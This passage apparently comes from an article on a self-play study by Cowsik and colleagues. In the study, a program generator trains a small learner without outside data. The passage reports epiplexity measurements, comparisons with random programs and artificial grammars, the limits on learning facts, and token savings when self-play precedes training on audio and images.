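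The search matters as well as the programming language. The learner improved much more slowly when it trained on randomly chosen programs instead of the generator's. A sample of 164 million random programs contained none that produced Fibonacci numbers or a geometric sequence, while the generator had found both by round 512. Training on strings from artificial grammars worked better than self-play for text and code, but worse for images, music and speech.

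Cowsik and colleagues also measured epiplexity. They trained new learners on programs from different stages of the generator's training, and found that including later stages added learnable information and improved predictions of real data. This is the steady growth that Liu, Qi and colleagues ask for, and it happened without any outside information. But the learner started with no knowledge, so even simple patterns were new to it. A pretrained model already knows those patterns, so the result doesn't show that such a model could keep finding new ones this way. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the 4B models used in most self-play experiments.

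The researchers used prediction errors on web text and DNA to choose the training settings, so the system did receive some information about real data, though much less than it would have from training on the data itself. Neither that information nor the search can supply facts. A program can produce the number 3,475, but nothing in the system connects it with the Moon's diameter in kilometers. Cowsik and colleagues accept that facts about a particular world have to come from contact with that world.

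They therefore also tested self-play as preparation for ordinary training. A model that began with self-play needed 320 million tokens to finish learning from sound recordings, compared with 496 million for one that began with random weights. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. These totals exclude the computing time spent on self-play. By the end of training, the difference in error between the two models had narrowed considerably.
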